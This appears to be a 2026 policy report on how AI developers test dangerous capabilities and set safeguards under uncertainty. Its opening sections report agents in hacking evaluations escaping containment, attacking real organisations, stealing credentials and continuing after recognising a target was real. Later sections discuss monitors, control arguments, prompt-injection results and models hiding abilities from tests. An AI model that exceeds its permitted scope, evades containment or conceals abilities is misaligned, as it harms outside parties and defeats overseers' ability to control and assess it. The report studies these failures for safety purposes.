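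OpenAI had missed earlier signs. Its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 2026) says that in late May, one of the company's teams saw an agent reach the internet without permission. In early July, OpenAI fixed some faults and resumed its hacking tests before it understood the wider problem. The agents then also compromised part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but was not running them on these tests. It found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

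The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three cases in test environments run by its partner Irregular.

- Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It took credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of company data. It recognised in all four runs that the system was real and carried on.
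- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's stolen credentials to get further into its systems.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

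Two of the three organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third by the end of July. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that the designers of the first test had believed no real organisation used the fictional name. In a separate disclosure on 4 August, OpenAI (2026) reported a similar accident, in which one of its models attacked a real website whose address matched the name of a fictional target in Irregular's tests.

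The UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs in which agents were supposed to attack only a simulated network. In ten of the runs, they took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to try to push malicious code to a software project, but the maintainer refused it. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused its accounts. AISI found no resulting harm, but it says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant.

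### Did the tests rely on weak agents?

OpenAI's isolation depended on the agents being too weak to defeat it. The company had tested the isolation, and nobody had left it open by mistake. It failed because the agents were better at attacking software than its designers had allowed for. ExploitGym was supposed to measure that same skill, so OpenAI had in effect relied on an inability argument about its test environment before it had the test result. It had no monitor as a backup in case the argument was wrong.

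In Anthropic's cases, a configuration error in Irregular's environment let the agents reach the internet without having to defeat any defences. They then used basic techniques against poorly protected systems. A less capable agent could have done some of the same damage, and correct settings would have prevented the damage even with a more capable one. Still, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the environment's configuration.

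AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a real attacker would. None of them tried to break out of the isolation that protected AISI's other systems. AISI assumed the agents were weak when it decided to grant access. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier generations of models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as they improved. AISI was also relying partly on good behaviour. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed such an instruction.

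The tasks themselves also made misbehaviour more likely. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. In some of AISI's runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe the task had no legitimate solution. Evaluators need hard tasks to find an agent's limits, but an agent that cannot solve a task legitimately has more reason to look for another way. AISI notes that this is only a partial explanation, since agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had all the instructions they needed.

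### What safer testing costs

All three organisations stopped some of their work. Anthropic halted its hacking evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It resumed them after building a classifier, a separate AI system that blocks an agent's attempts to escape and alerts a person. It also paused riskier training tasks for several weeks. Outside partners that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now keep internet access off by default and check the isolation before every evaluation. They must also confirm that each task is solvable, tell the agent what it may not touch, and monitor it as it works.

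OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models and moved staff to security, at what it called "significant cost and delays to frontier research". In late August, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. Staff are expected to pause the work if they receive one of the most severe alerts and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false.

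Testing did not cause all of that delay. The agents had first reached the internet during training, which OpenAI would have done even if it never measured hacking ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also attributes the new precautions to preliminary evidence that its Astra model might reach the Critical level for hacking. Some of the delay therefore came from preparing for an ability that OpenAI had not yet confirmed.

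AISI paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations for about two months. It announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) that it could resume most of its testing, after tightening control of internet access, adding monitoring during each run, and reconsidering how it designs evaluations. If the length of tasks that agents can finish doubles every four months, it grows by about 40% in two months, so a pause in testing also makes the existing results less useful.

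Safer tests may also be less accurate. An agent without internet access cannot download the tools that a real attacker would use, so it may score lower than it would in an attack. CSIS concludes that safe tests cannot fully reproduce real conditions and, after these containment failures, should not try to. Evaluators can recover some of the missing realism with simulations. AISI has since used them to study GPT-6 Astra, which attempted unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models. But a model may recognise a simulation, and evaluators still have to guess how much the remaining lack of realism lowers its score.

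Developers that test agents therefore have to make worst-case assumptions about the test environment, even if they hope to avoid them for the product. AISI now says that evaluations should assume a capable model may try to go beyond its instructions, and that containment should work even if the model tries to get out. These precautions add a burden to each test, but a much smaller one than they would add to a public product, because a test environment has few users and no customers.

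### Filters that catch harmless requests

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a small group of security teams and companies that run important software, through Project Glasswing. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the company went from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing a public model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, in less than three months. When Fable 5's filters detect a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

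Anthropic tuned these filters cautiously so that it could release the model quickly, and warned that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. On average, they triggered in less than 5% of sessions. That figure includes some real attempts at misuse, so it is not a false-alarm rate. The rate also varied widely between users. At first, the filters diverted most requests related to biology and chemistry, so a biologist would have triggered them every day, while a novelist might never have done so.

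Only part of this inconvenience comes from assuming an ability that tests have not shown. Anthropic had already found that models of this class were very good at hacking, so a developer that relied on tests would also have needed hacking filters. The biology filter rests on something closer to a worst-case assumption. Anthropic had previously blocked a narrow set of requests about biological weapons but was "no longer certain" that this was enough, so it widened the filter to cover most of biology. How much of the inconvenience was unnecessary depends on how likely it was that the model lacked the dangerous ability.

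False alarms usually outnumber real ones because few users are malicious. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one session in 10,000 is malicious, and that a filter catches 95% of those but also flags 2% of harmless sessions. In a million sessions, it would stop 95 of the 100 malicious ones and interrupt about 20,000 harmless ones, or about 210 for each malicious session stopped. Those interruptions may be justified if they prevent a catastrophe, but not if the model could not have helped cause one anyway.

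Business customers also lose some privacy. Anthropic keeps all traffic on these models for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests. The company says it uses the data only for safety and logs each time staff look at it.

### Points lost on ordinary work

Anthropic's next release made it possible to estimate how much the filters reduce performance. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) compares their published scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 agent tasks in subjects such as physics simulation, engineering design and formal proofs. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The filters therefore lowered the score by 5.1 percentage points, or about 8%, on a test with no hacking tasks.

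The size of the loss is uncertain. Each score has a standard error of about two points, and if the two errors were independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 7% of the time. But in a footnote, Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which the filters intervened, so it probably reflects a real effect. Anthropic adds that these were earlier and less precise filters, so users of the released version may lose less. Even with the loss, Fable 5.1 scored higher than Fable 5 (42.0%) and Claude Opus 5 (52.3%).

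A filter that hands requests to another model can also create a security problem. In some of Anthropic's tests, attackers hid instructions in material the agent would read. Against the stronger of two attackers, 64% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1 went to a fallback model, and every successful attack came through one of the fallback model's responses. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 responses that Fable 5.1 gave itself. The comparison is not quite fair, because the filters send the most dangerous-looking requests to the fallback model. However, Anthropic also reports that Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks measures slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1, since the fallback models answer some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. Blocking the filtered requests outright would avoid this but inconvenience honest users more.

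### Waiting for access

Developers can spare some honest users these drawbacks by checking who they are and giving them a version with fewer filters, but vetting is slow. In June, Anthropic said that some biomedical researchers would be able to apply for access to Mythos 5's biology abilities within weeks. By the start of September, according to paddo, it had enrolled its first participants, all from American organisations. Security teams outside Project Glasswing were still waiting for a programme that Anthropic had promised "in the near future".

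Defenders may need access to AI models at short notice. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, its security team investigated with open-source models that it ran itself. According to paddo, the team had found that other models' safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers. CSIS notes that AI helped the team reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme only after the attack. The software developer Willison considers the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes it harder to secure software.

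Restricted access also gives power to those who have it, and to whoever selects them. Anthropic said in June that it would expand access to Mythos 5 in consultation with the US government. A company with access can find and repair flaws in its software sooner than a competitor or a small foreign firm without access can. Laboratories without access are at a disadvantage in research too. Anthropic says its own protein designers used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold.

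One compromise is to give people a model's results without letting them direct the model. All of Anthropic's enterprise customers can use a product that scans their code with Mythos 5.1 and reports the flaws it finds. They get much of the defensive benefit but cannot ask the model to attack somebody else. This works for a well-defined job like scanning code, but less well for investigating an unfamiliar attack or for open-ended research, where the user needs to ask new questions.

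### Users who go elsewhere

People who cannot get past a closed model's filter can use a model with published weights, which has none. AISI found that these models trailed the best closed models at hacking by six to ten months through most of 2025, and that the gap had narrowed to between four and seven months for recent models. Defenders can use that time to fix their software if they have access to the better model.

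When users leave, the developer also loses the chance to monitor suspicious ones, close their accounts and learn from their attempts, because it cannot see what anyone does with a model on their own machine. Hugging Face's use of its own models shows that honest users switch to alternatives too. One case is not enough to estimate how many do, but the number should rise as false alarms increase.

Adding safeguards before any test requires them may also have a political drawback, because the developer loses the chance for a test result to serve as a clear event that could prompt governments and rivals to act together.

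### Can better filters lower the cost?

Many of these problems arise because filters cannot yet distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but the filters have improved quickly. According to Anthropic, between Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.1 in September, false alarms from the hacking filters fell by 60% and the biology filters triggered 85% less often on harmless questions. With the invented numbers above, a 60% reduction would lower the number of harmless sessions interrupted for each malicious one from about 210 to about 84.

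Some of the improvement may come from a change in the rules. Anthropic now lets all users ask Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code, while requests to exploit flaws still go to Opus 4.8. If a developer stops blocking a category of work, false alarms fall even if the filter is no better at recognising attackers. That is a reasonable choice if the category mostly helps defenders, but the developer accepts more risk in exchange for fewer interruptions.

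Protection does not seem to have collapsed as the filters became less intrusive. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, which is a way past the filters that works on almost any request, though UK AISI made progress towards one in a short trial. For Fable 5.1, paddo reports that the testing company Trajectory Labs sent 6,500 requests over 74 hours and could not get a working exploit from that model alone, but got four when it also used a second, weaker model. Because the tests differed, they cannot show whether the newer filters are stronger or weaker.

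Agents benefit less from better filters than chatbots do, because a filter has many chances to interrupt a long task. Suppose a filter wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless requests, each independently, and an update cuts this rate by 60%.

| Requests in the task | Chance of a false alarm before the update | Chance after the update |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.4% |
| 50 | 5% | 2% |
| 500 | 39% | 18% |
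| 2,000 | 86% | 55% |

If agents' tasks grow from 500 requests to 2,000, an interruption is more likely after the update than it was on the shorter tasks before the update. Real requests within one task resemble one another, so false alarms will probably cluster in certain kinds of work, and many long tasks will finish without any. The filters still have to improve about as fast as tasks get longer to keep the number of interrupted tasks from rising.

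## What do developers and governments do when tests are inconclusive?

Tests often do not show clearly whether an agent is too weak to be dangerous or capable of serious harm. A developer can then release the agent with light safeguards until it is proved dangerous, or with strong ones until it is proved safe. From 2023 to 2026, the leading companies moved from the first approach towards the second, at least for biology and hacking.

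Anthropic changed its written rules first. Its original policy of September 2023 committed the company to stricter safeguards if a model exceeded a stated ability threshold. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in October 2024 the company stopped relying on tests chosen in advance. It began to require an affirmative case that each model was far enough below the thresholds, so a model with unclear results could no longer pass by default.

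### The precautions of 2025

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, still met that requirement for biology. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or use weapons of mass destruction. But the model had improved on some proxy tasks for biological weapons, and Anthropic expected later models to come close to the threshold or cross it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company decided to strengthen the protections for its next top model before knowing whether they were necessary. It wanted them ready in time and expected the first versions to need improvement.

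That model was Claude Opus 4, released in May. It did clearly better than its predecessor on some of the proxy tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. Anthropic had not yet determined whether it crossed the threshold, and noted that this takes longer the closer a model gets. It released the model with the stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), and said it might remove them if they proved unnecessary. The protections included filters that blocked a narrow range of information about biological weapons, rewards for people who reported ways past the filters, and limits on how fast data could leave the company's systems, to slow any theft of the model's weights.

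Anthropic still used its tests to decide how far the precaution should go. It concluded that Opus 4 did not need the next level of protection, ASL-4, and that the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 did not come near the ASL-3 threshold.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July for ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run code. The company wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, its threshold for High. It treated the model as High anyway. Its tests might have understated the model's ability, but they could also have overstated it, because an agent with web access can look up answers instead of solving the problems.

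Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee who believed it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release ChatGPT agent without such safeguards. OpenAI made the same choice for GPT-5's reasoning model. *Risky Business*, by NTI, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, recommends the decision on ChatGPT agent as an example for other developers.

A precaution helps only where it is applied. In *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Constantin (2026) reports that Anthropic's biology filters did not cover its contractors' traffic from May 2025, when the company introduced them, until April 2026. Contractors are probably less dangerous than the general public, but for those 11 months the filters gave no protection against any contractor who was dangerous.

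### The zone of ambiguity

By February 2026, Anthropic no longer expected its thresholds to give clear answers. When it announced version 3.0 of its policy, it described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. But those tests were too easy to show convincingly that the risk was high, which is the problem Righetti had described in 2024.

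Anthropic had looked for better evidence by supporting a large trial in a real laboratory. The results were still ambiguous, especially because more powerful models were available by the time the work was finished. A trial that takes longer than the gap between models can't easily show that current models are safe, though it can provide evidence that they are dangerous. If an older model helped people in the laboratory, newer ones probably would too, but if it made no difference, a newer one still might.

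Some researchers think the evidence is less ambiguous than this. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), published by RAND, argues that safety assessments place too much weight on tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and struggle to write down. One of its examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed the complex chemistry needed to build an explosive. The example shows that a determined person can sometimes overcome a lack of practical skill, but it is weaker evidence of how often this happens, or of whether it would happen in work with living viruses.

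Anthropic could deal with its own uncertainty by adding filters, but in 2023 it had also expected that a model crossing one of its thresholds would give it evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. That did not happen, because a company that can say only that it has not ruled out a danger gives its rivals little reason to accept expensive restrictions. Anthropic acknowledged that "our internal uncertainty translates into a weak external case" for collective action.

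The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to leave doubtful cases undecided. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, that declaring a higher threshold crossed could have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause in development. The February revision removed the implied promise to pause if the company could not keep risks acceptable. It also turned the most demanding safeguards, such as protecting weights against hostile states, into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. The company kept its existing protections and promised to report on the overall risk from its models publicly every three to six months.

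Williams and Freund at first reacted badly to the revision, mainly because they thought it made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They came to see it more favourably because the old promise had an escape clause, they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an honest statement of limits to a commitment it would not keep. But they point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They also worry that other companies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

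### A mixed verdict on Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's current policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. CB-2 is the ability to replace the scarce, world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop new weapons.

In its September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that it was difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1. It treated the new model as having CB-1 abilities, as it had with earlier ones. It judged from mixed evidence, and with some uncertainty, that the model fell short of CB-2.

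| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Two long planning tasks in virology | 0.81 and 0.87 (Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable) |
| Virology questions that include images | 0.58, compared with 0.22 for human experts |
| Analysing and designing RNA sequences, compared with 57 human specialists | Above the 75th percentile on design and the 90th on prediction |
| Biology experts' ratings of the model's help, from 0 to 4 | Median of 2 |
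| Three chemistry experts' ratings on the same scale | Two found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and one gave it 0 |

Another exercise came closer to the question behind CB-2. Five teams, each with a biologist and an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the five biologists specialised in plant diseases. Their teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best of the other teams beat one of the specialists' teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. This suggests that the model can largely make up for missing specialist knowledge at the planning stage, at least when the user already has a PhD in biology.

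Anthropic gave more weight to the weaknesses its testers reported. The model rarely proposed anything new, and it built on a user's poor question instead of challenging it. It also reassured users about practical obstacles until they objected, and sometimes misreported the findings of published studies. Users who knew the field caught many of these errors, but others kept working from them. A team without a leading specialist would therefore lack the person most likely to notice the model's mistakes.

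The verdict made less difference to the public than it might seem. Under its policy, Anthropic must give a model at CB-2 protections at least as strong as ASL-3 over a wider range of uses. It had already widened its biology filters for Fable 5 and kept them for Fable 5.1, even though it placed both below CB-2. Testing still influenced the level of protection, since the weaker Claude Opus 5 had narrower filters. But Anthropic designed its filters for a more capable model than its tests had shown. It also chose a wider safety margin for hacking because the model's ability had increased.

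Anthropic has not said what result would settle whether a model has reached CB-2, so nobody outside the company can tell how close Claude Mythos 5.2 came. When it released Claude Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic called its decision to place that model below the threshold "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. In November it placed Mythos 5.2 below the threshold too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the November decision but wants to know what higher score would have changed it. He is not convinced that the method will catch a sudden improvement in advance.

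There is some evidence that the filters have stopped actual attempts at misuse. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Misuse of Its AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic says it stopped misuse that could have supported biological weapons. But a blocked attempt does not show how far the user would have got without the filter, so it cannot resolve the doubt about the model's ability.

### Was Shlegeris right?

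In early 2025, Shlegeris predicted that inability arguments would fail within a year. For the most immediate dangers, he was largely right. Anthropic gave up the argument that its models couldn't help novices make biological weapons in May 2025, and OpenAI did the same in July. In February 2026, OpenAI also gave up the inability argument for hacking at its "High" capability level.

Developers used the argument for longer with more demanding thresholds. In February 2026, OpenAI still used it for its AI self-improvement threshold, and Google DeepMind used it for critical hacking ability and for scheming. Anthropic was still using it for its threshold on new biological weapons that November.

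Many people expected the argument to fail when models became able to take dangerous actions, which is how Transformer explained the prediction that the practice might end. But in biology, companies abandoned the argument earlier, when they could no longer show that their models were unable to help. In hacking, models soon clearly had the ability, as OpenAI's agents demonstrated when they broke into Hugging Face.

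### How the rules allow for doubt

If OpenAI cannot rule out that a model has reached a capability threshold, it now treats the model as having reached it. The requirements then depend on the danger. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of the 2025 rules, a High rating in biology requires security controls and, for public release, safeguards against misuse, while a High rating in AI self-improvement requires only security controls. According to the same analysis, OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to models at the Critical level.

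In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. A model reaches this level if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company reached its conclusion only the night before the announcement, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments.

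OpenAI acted on preliminary evidence about Astra, before it had reached a firm conclusion. It immediately paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, and began to monitor all use of Astra with tools, not just training and evaluations. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

Google DeepMind relies on alert thresholds set below its critical levels. It runs harder tests on models that cross an alert threshold, as Gemini 3 Pro did for hacking. OpenAI's rule is stricter in doubtful cases, because a model that might have reached a threshold gets the safeguards for that threshold. Google DeepMind's rule gives an earlier warning, but the company still has to judge whether the harder tests are good enough.

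The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI explicitly requires a safety margin. Williams and Freund note that the code spells out the relevant duties in the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it must set criteria for acceptable risk in advance and leave a margin when they apply them. The margin has to allow for under-elicitation, improvements made after a test, and safeguards that attackers might get around, which are most of the reasons a low score can mislead.

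However, the code does not specify how large the margin should be, and companies have struggled to choose a number. Anthropic's first policy included a sixfold buffer between a tested model and the threshold, but the company dropped the figure in 2024 because it thought the science of evaluation was too immature to set one precisely. A regulator can check that a company has left a margin and explained it, but will find it harder to prove that the margin is too small.

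| Rule | How it deals with doubt |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Treats a model as having reached a threshold if it cannot rule this out |
| Anthropic | Requires a strong argument for safety, and sometimes adds safeguards below the threshold |
| Google DeepMind | Sets an alert threshold below each critical level |
| EU Code of Practice | Requires a safety margin but leaves its size to the company |

American rules have focused on getting information from developers. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, and SB 53 also requires quarterly risk reports. Neither law specifies what a company should conclude from an ambiguous test. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the federal institute now called CAISI access to major new models before release. Government testers can use such access to check a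 company's results, and they may know about attacks that the company does not. But if their own tests are also inconclusive, somebody still has to decide whether the release can go ahead.

### Can anyone make a convincing case for a dangerous model?

A company that can no longer argue that its model is unable to cause harm needs a different kind of safety case. Some people in the industry want the pace of AI development to depend on such cases. A company would have to convince outside auditors that a model will not cause harm or escape human control, and stop development until it had answered their objections.

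*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) opposes this plan. Westover, writing for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to make judgements with no principled basis, under heavy pressure to let development continue. He expects that they would approve dangerous models and that companies would carry on as before, but with the auditors' endorsement.

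He also thinks the plan would act too late. Even if developers knew exactly where the danger began, they should not wait until then to act, because safeguards may take longer to work than expected. Thieves could also steal a poorly secured company's methods and build a dangerous model, even if the company never deploys one.

Westover would prefer limits that don't depend on assessing a particular model, such as a ban on using models less than six months old for AI research, or a cap on the computing power spent on that research. These limits would work equally well when tests were inconclusive, but they would also restrict harmless models, which is the usual drawback of a worst-case assumption.

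Anthropic's policy already addresses some of these objections. The company found fixed lists of controls too rigid for future models whose abilities it could not foresee, so it instead asks for a "strong argument" that particular kinds of attacker will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. At higher thresholds, the argument must cover stolen weights and malicious employees as well as public use. This requirement partly answers Westover's point about deployment, but it does not clearly cover the theft of research ideas.

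Anthropic accepts that developers will disagree about what counts as a good argument. It proposes that independent bodies decide, preferably under national rules that countries try to keep consistent. Westover would reply that these bodies cannot apply standards that do not exist yet.

People who work on safety cases also dispute the claim that nobody knows how to make one. Lawrence Chan of METR told Transformer that once a model can do dangerous things, the argument becomes that it cannot do them "given we're looking at it super hard". This is a control argument, which testers can check by trying to defeat the safeguards.

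But Chan thought the field was "not at all" ready to rely on such tests. Geoffrey Irving of AISI had written in August 2024 that researchers could not yet build full safety cases for significantly more advanced models. Defenders and critics of safety cases therefore largely agreed about how immature the methods were, but disagreed about whether to use and improve them while development continued or to slow development first.

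At least one outside reviewer has rejected a company's argument. In its first Risk Report, in February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May, with access to some unpublished material, and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. This counts against Westover's prediction that auditors would approve whatever companies gave them. However, METR could not stop anything, because under Anthropic's policy the chief executive and one other senior official make the final decision. A company would have much more reason to pressure an auditor that could halt its work.

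Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, raises a different objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She thinks it is too early to talk about verifying safety cases for loss of control, because companies' claims are too vague to confirm or disprove. She wants outside investigators to work more like scientists, by forming hypotheses about the risk, looking for evidence in many ways and publishing as much of it as they can.

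She gives three reasons for publishing. Companies mostly learn about one another's safety methods from public documents, because social and legal obstacles make it hard to share details privately. Scientists outside the companies could help set standards, and they have less to gain from fast progress. Readers could also judge the investigators, which would make it harder for a company to hire a friendly one.

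Anthropic published its case on misalignment, including the claim about covert capabilities, in its August risk report. Under its policy, external reviewers receive almost everything and at least 200 employees can read the full text, but the public sees a redacted version. A scientist who sees only the public version can therefore follow the structure of the argument but cannot check all the evidence. METR's finding that Anthropic might already have crossed its early-warning threshold is hard to check for the same reason.

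Cotra accepts that investigators will have to leave out some commercial secrets. Publishing evidence about biological weapons is harder to justify, because it could help the people the safeguards are meant to stop. When Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections, it withheld details of the attacks it considered most important, to avoid encouraging anyone to try them. Specialists can examine such evidence in private, but everyone else then has to trust their judgement.

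## When is a test worth more than assuming the ability is there?

A developer with an inconclusive result can keep its safeguards on, remove them, or pay for another test. It can use decision theory to compare all three options in one calculation. The numbers in this section are invented, because nobody has good estimates for real agents, but they illustrate how the best choice depends on the costs, the harm and the quality of the test.

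### The cost-to-harm rule

Suppose the safeguards cost C, counting everything from engineers' time to the honest users whom the filters block. If the agent has the dangerous ability, the safeguards avert a harm H. If it lacks the ability, they avert nothing. H is an average over what might happen if a capable agent went unguarded, so it already allows for the chance that nobody misuses it. If p is the probability that the agent has the ability, the safeguards avert pH on average. They are worth having when pH is greater than C, or

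p > C/H

Suppose C is $5 million and H is $100 million, so the threshold is 5%. Before any test, the developer thinks there is a 20% chance the agent has the ability. The expected loss is $20 million without safeguards and $5 million with them, so the developer should switch them on, even though the agent probably lacks the ability.

Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, apply the same rule to a doctor's choice between watching a patient and treating aggressively. They score an untreated patient as 1 if healthy and 0 if ill. If treatment removes all the harm of the illness but its side effects leave every treated patient at 0.95, the doctor should treat when the probability of illness is above 5%.

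The hard part for AI is estimating H. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes basing misuse thresholds on expected harm. It suggests a minimum threshold for hacking, though important numbers are still uncertain. For biology, it lacks expert estimates of how much AI helps at each stage of an attack.

### Two tests, two decisions

Now suppose the developer can test the agent. The test catches the ability with probability d when it is present, and raises a false alarm with probability f when it is absent. After a negative result, the probability that the agent has the ability is

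p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f))

Suppose 200 of 1,000 such agents have the ability, and a test catches it 70% of the time with a 10% false-alarm rate. The test misses 60 capable agents and correctly clears 720 others, so an agent that passes has a 60 in 780 chance of being capable, or 7.7%. This is above 5%, so the safeguards stay on. They would also stay on after a positive result, so the test doesn't affect the decision.

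If the test detects the ability 90% of the time, it misses 20 capable agents. An agent that tests negative then has a 2.7% chance of having the ability, which is low enough to remove the safeguards. The break-even detection rate is about 81%. If H is 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold for removing the safeguards drops to 0.5% and the break-even rate rises to about 98%.

Kaur derives an equivalent rule for how strong a clean result has to be. Let L be the cost of wrongly leaving the safeguards off divided by the cost of wrongly switching them on, and let O be the prior odds that the agent is dangerous. A capable agent's chance of passing the test, divided by an incapable agent's chance, must be no more than

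1 / (L × O)

If H is 100, the loss from wrongly leaving the safeguards off is 95 greater than the loss from having them on, so L is 95/5, or 19. With prior odds of one to four, the limit is 0.21. The ratio is 0.33 for the 70% test, which is above the limit, and 0.11 for the 90% test, which is below it.

A high detection rate is not enough by itself to make a test useful. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a procedure gives a positive result for 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones. A negative result is then 0.67 times as likely for an unsafe model as for a safe one, so it would lower the developer's estimate of the probability that the model is unsafe from 20% to only about 14%.

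Developers rarely know a test's detection rate, because they cannot be sure how much of an agent's ability they have brought out. A developer who thinks 70% and 90% equally likely should use the average, 80%, which is just below the break-even rate. Deliberate concealment lowers the detection rate. If one capable agent in ten would hide its ability completely, a test that catches 90% of the others catches 81% overall, which is roughly the break-even rate. With H at 1,000, if more than about 2% of capable agents would hide the ability, a test falls short of the break-even rate even if it catches all the others.

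A second test can help if it fails for different reasons than the first. If two independent 70% tests both come back negative, the probability that the ability is there falls to 2.7%, the same as after one negative 90% test.

### What a test is worth

The value of information is the amount by which a test lowers the expected loss when the developer decides after seeing the result. With the 90% test, the developer turns the safeguards on in 26% of cases, which adds 1.3 to the expected loss. The test misses a capable agent in 2% of cases, which adds another 2. The total is 3.3, compared with 5 for leaving the safeguards on without testing, so the test is worth 1.7.

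Following the 70% test would cost the developer 7.1, which is more than ignoring it would, so the test is worth nothing. A perfect test would be worth 4, because the developer would pay for safeguards only in the 20% of cases that need them. No test can be worth more than that, and the developer also has to subtract the expense of testing, the delay and any risk to outsiders.

Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, prove a similar result for firms that monitor agents already in use. If a firm cannot change its repairs in response to an evaluation's findings, the evaluation has no value to it, however large or frequent. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) advises evaluators to identify the decision a test will inform before designing it.

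A developer is therefore right to assume the ability is there when no available test could bring its probability below C/H. If a good enough test exists, a developer who assumes the ability anyway gives up the test's value, which in the example is 1.7, or about a third of the cost of the safeguards.

Tuberculosis testing provides an example with real data. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* (Decroo, Henríquez-Trujillo and colleagues, 2017) discusses HIV-positive patients in Uganda whose symptoms suggested tuberculosis but whose standard sputum test was negative. About 17% of them had the disease. Xpert, a rapid molecular test, detects 61% of cases in such patients and gives a false positive in 1% of those without tuberculosis. A calculation from Rwanda put the threshold for treatment at a 12% probability of disease.

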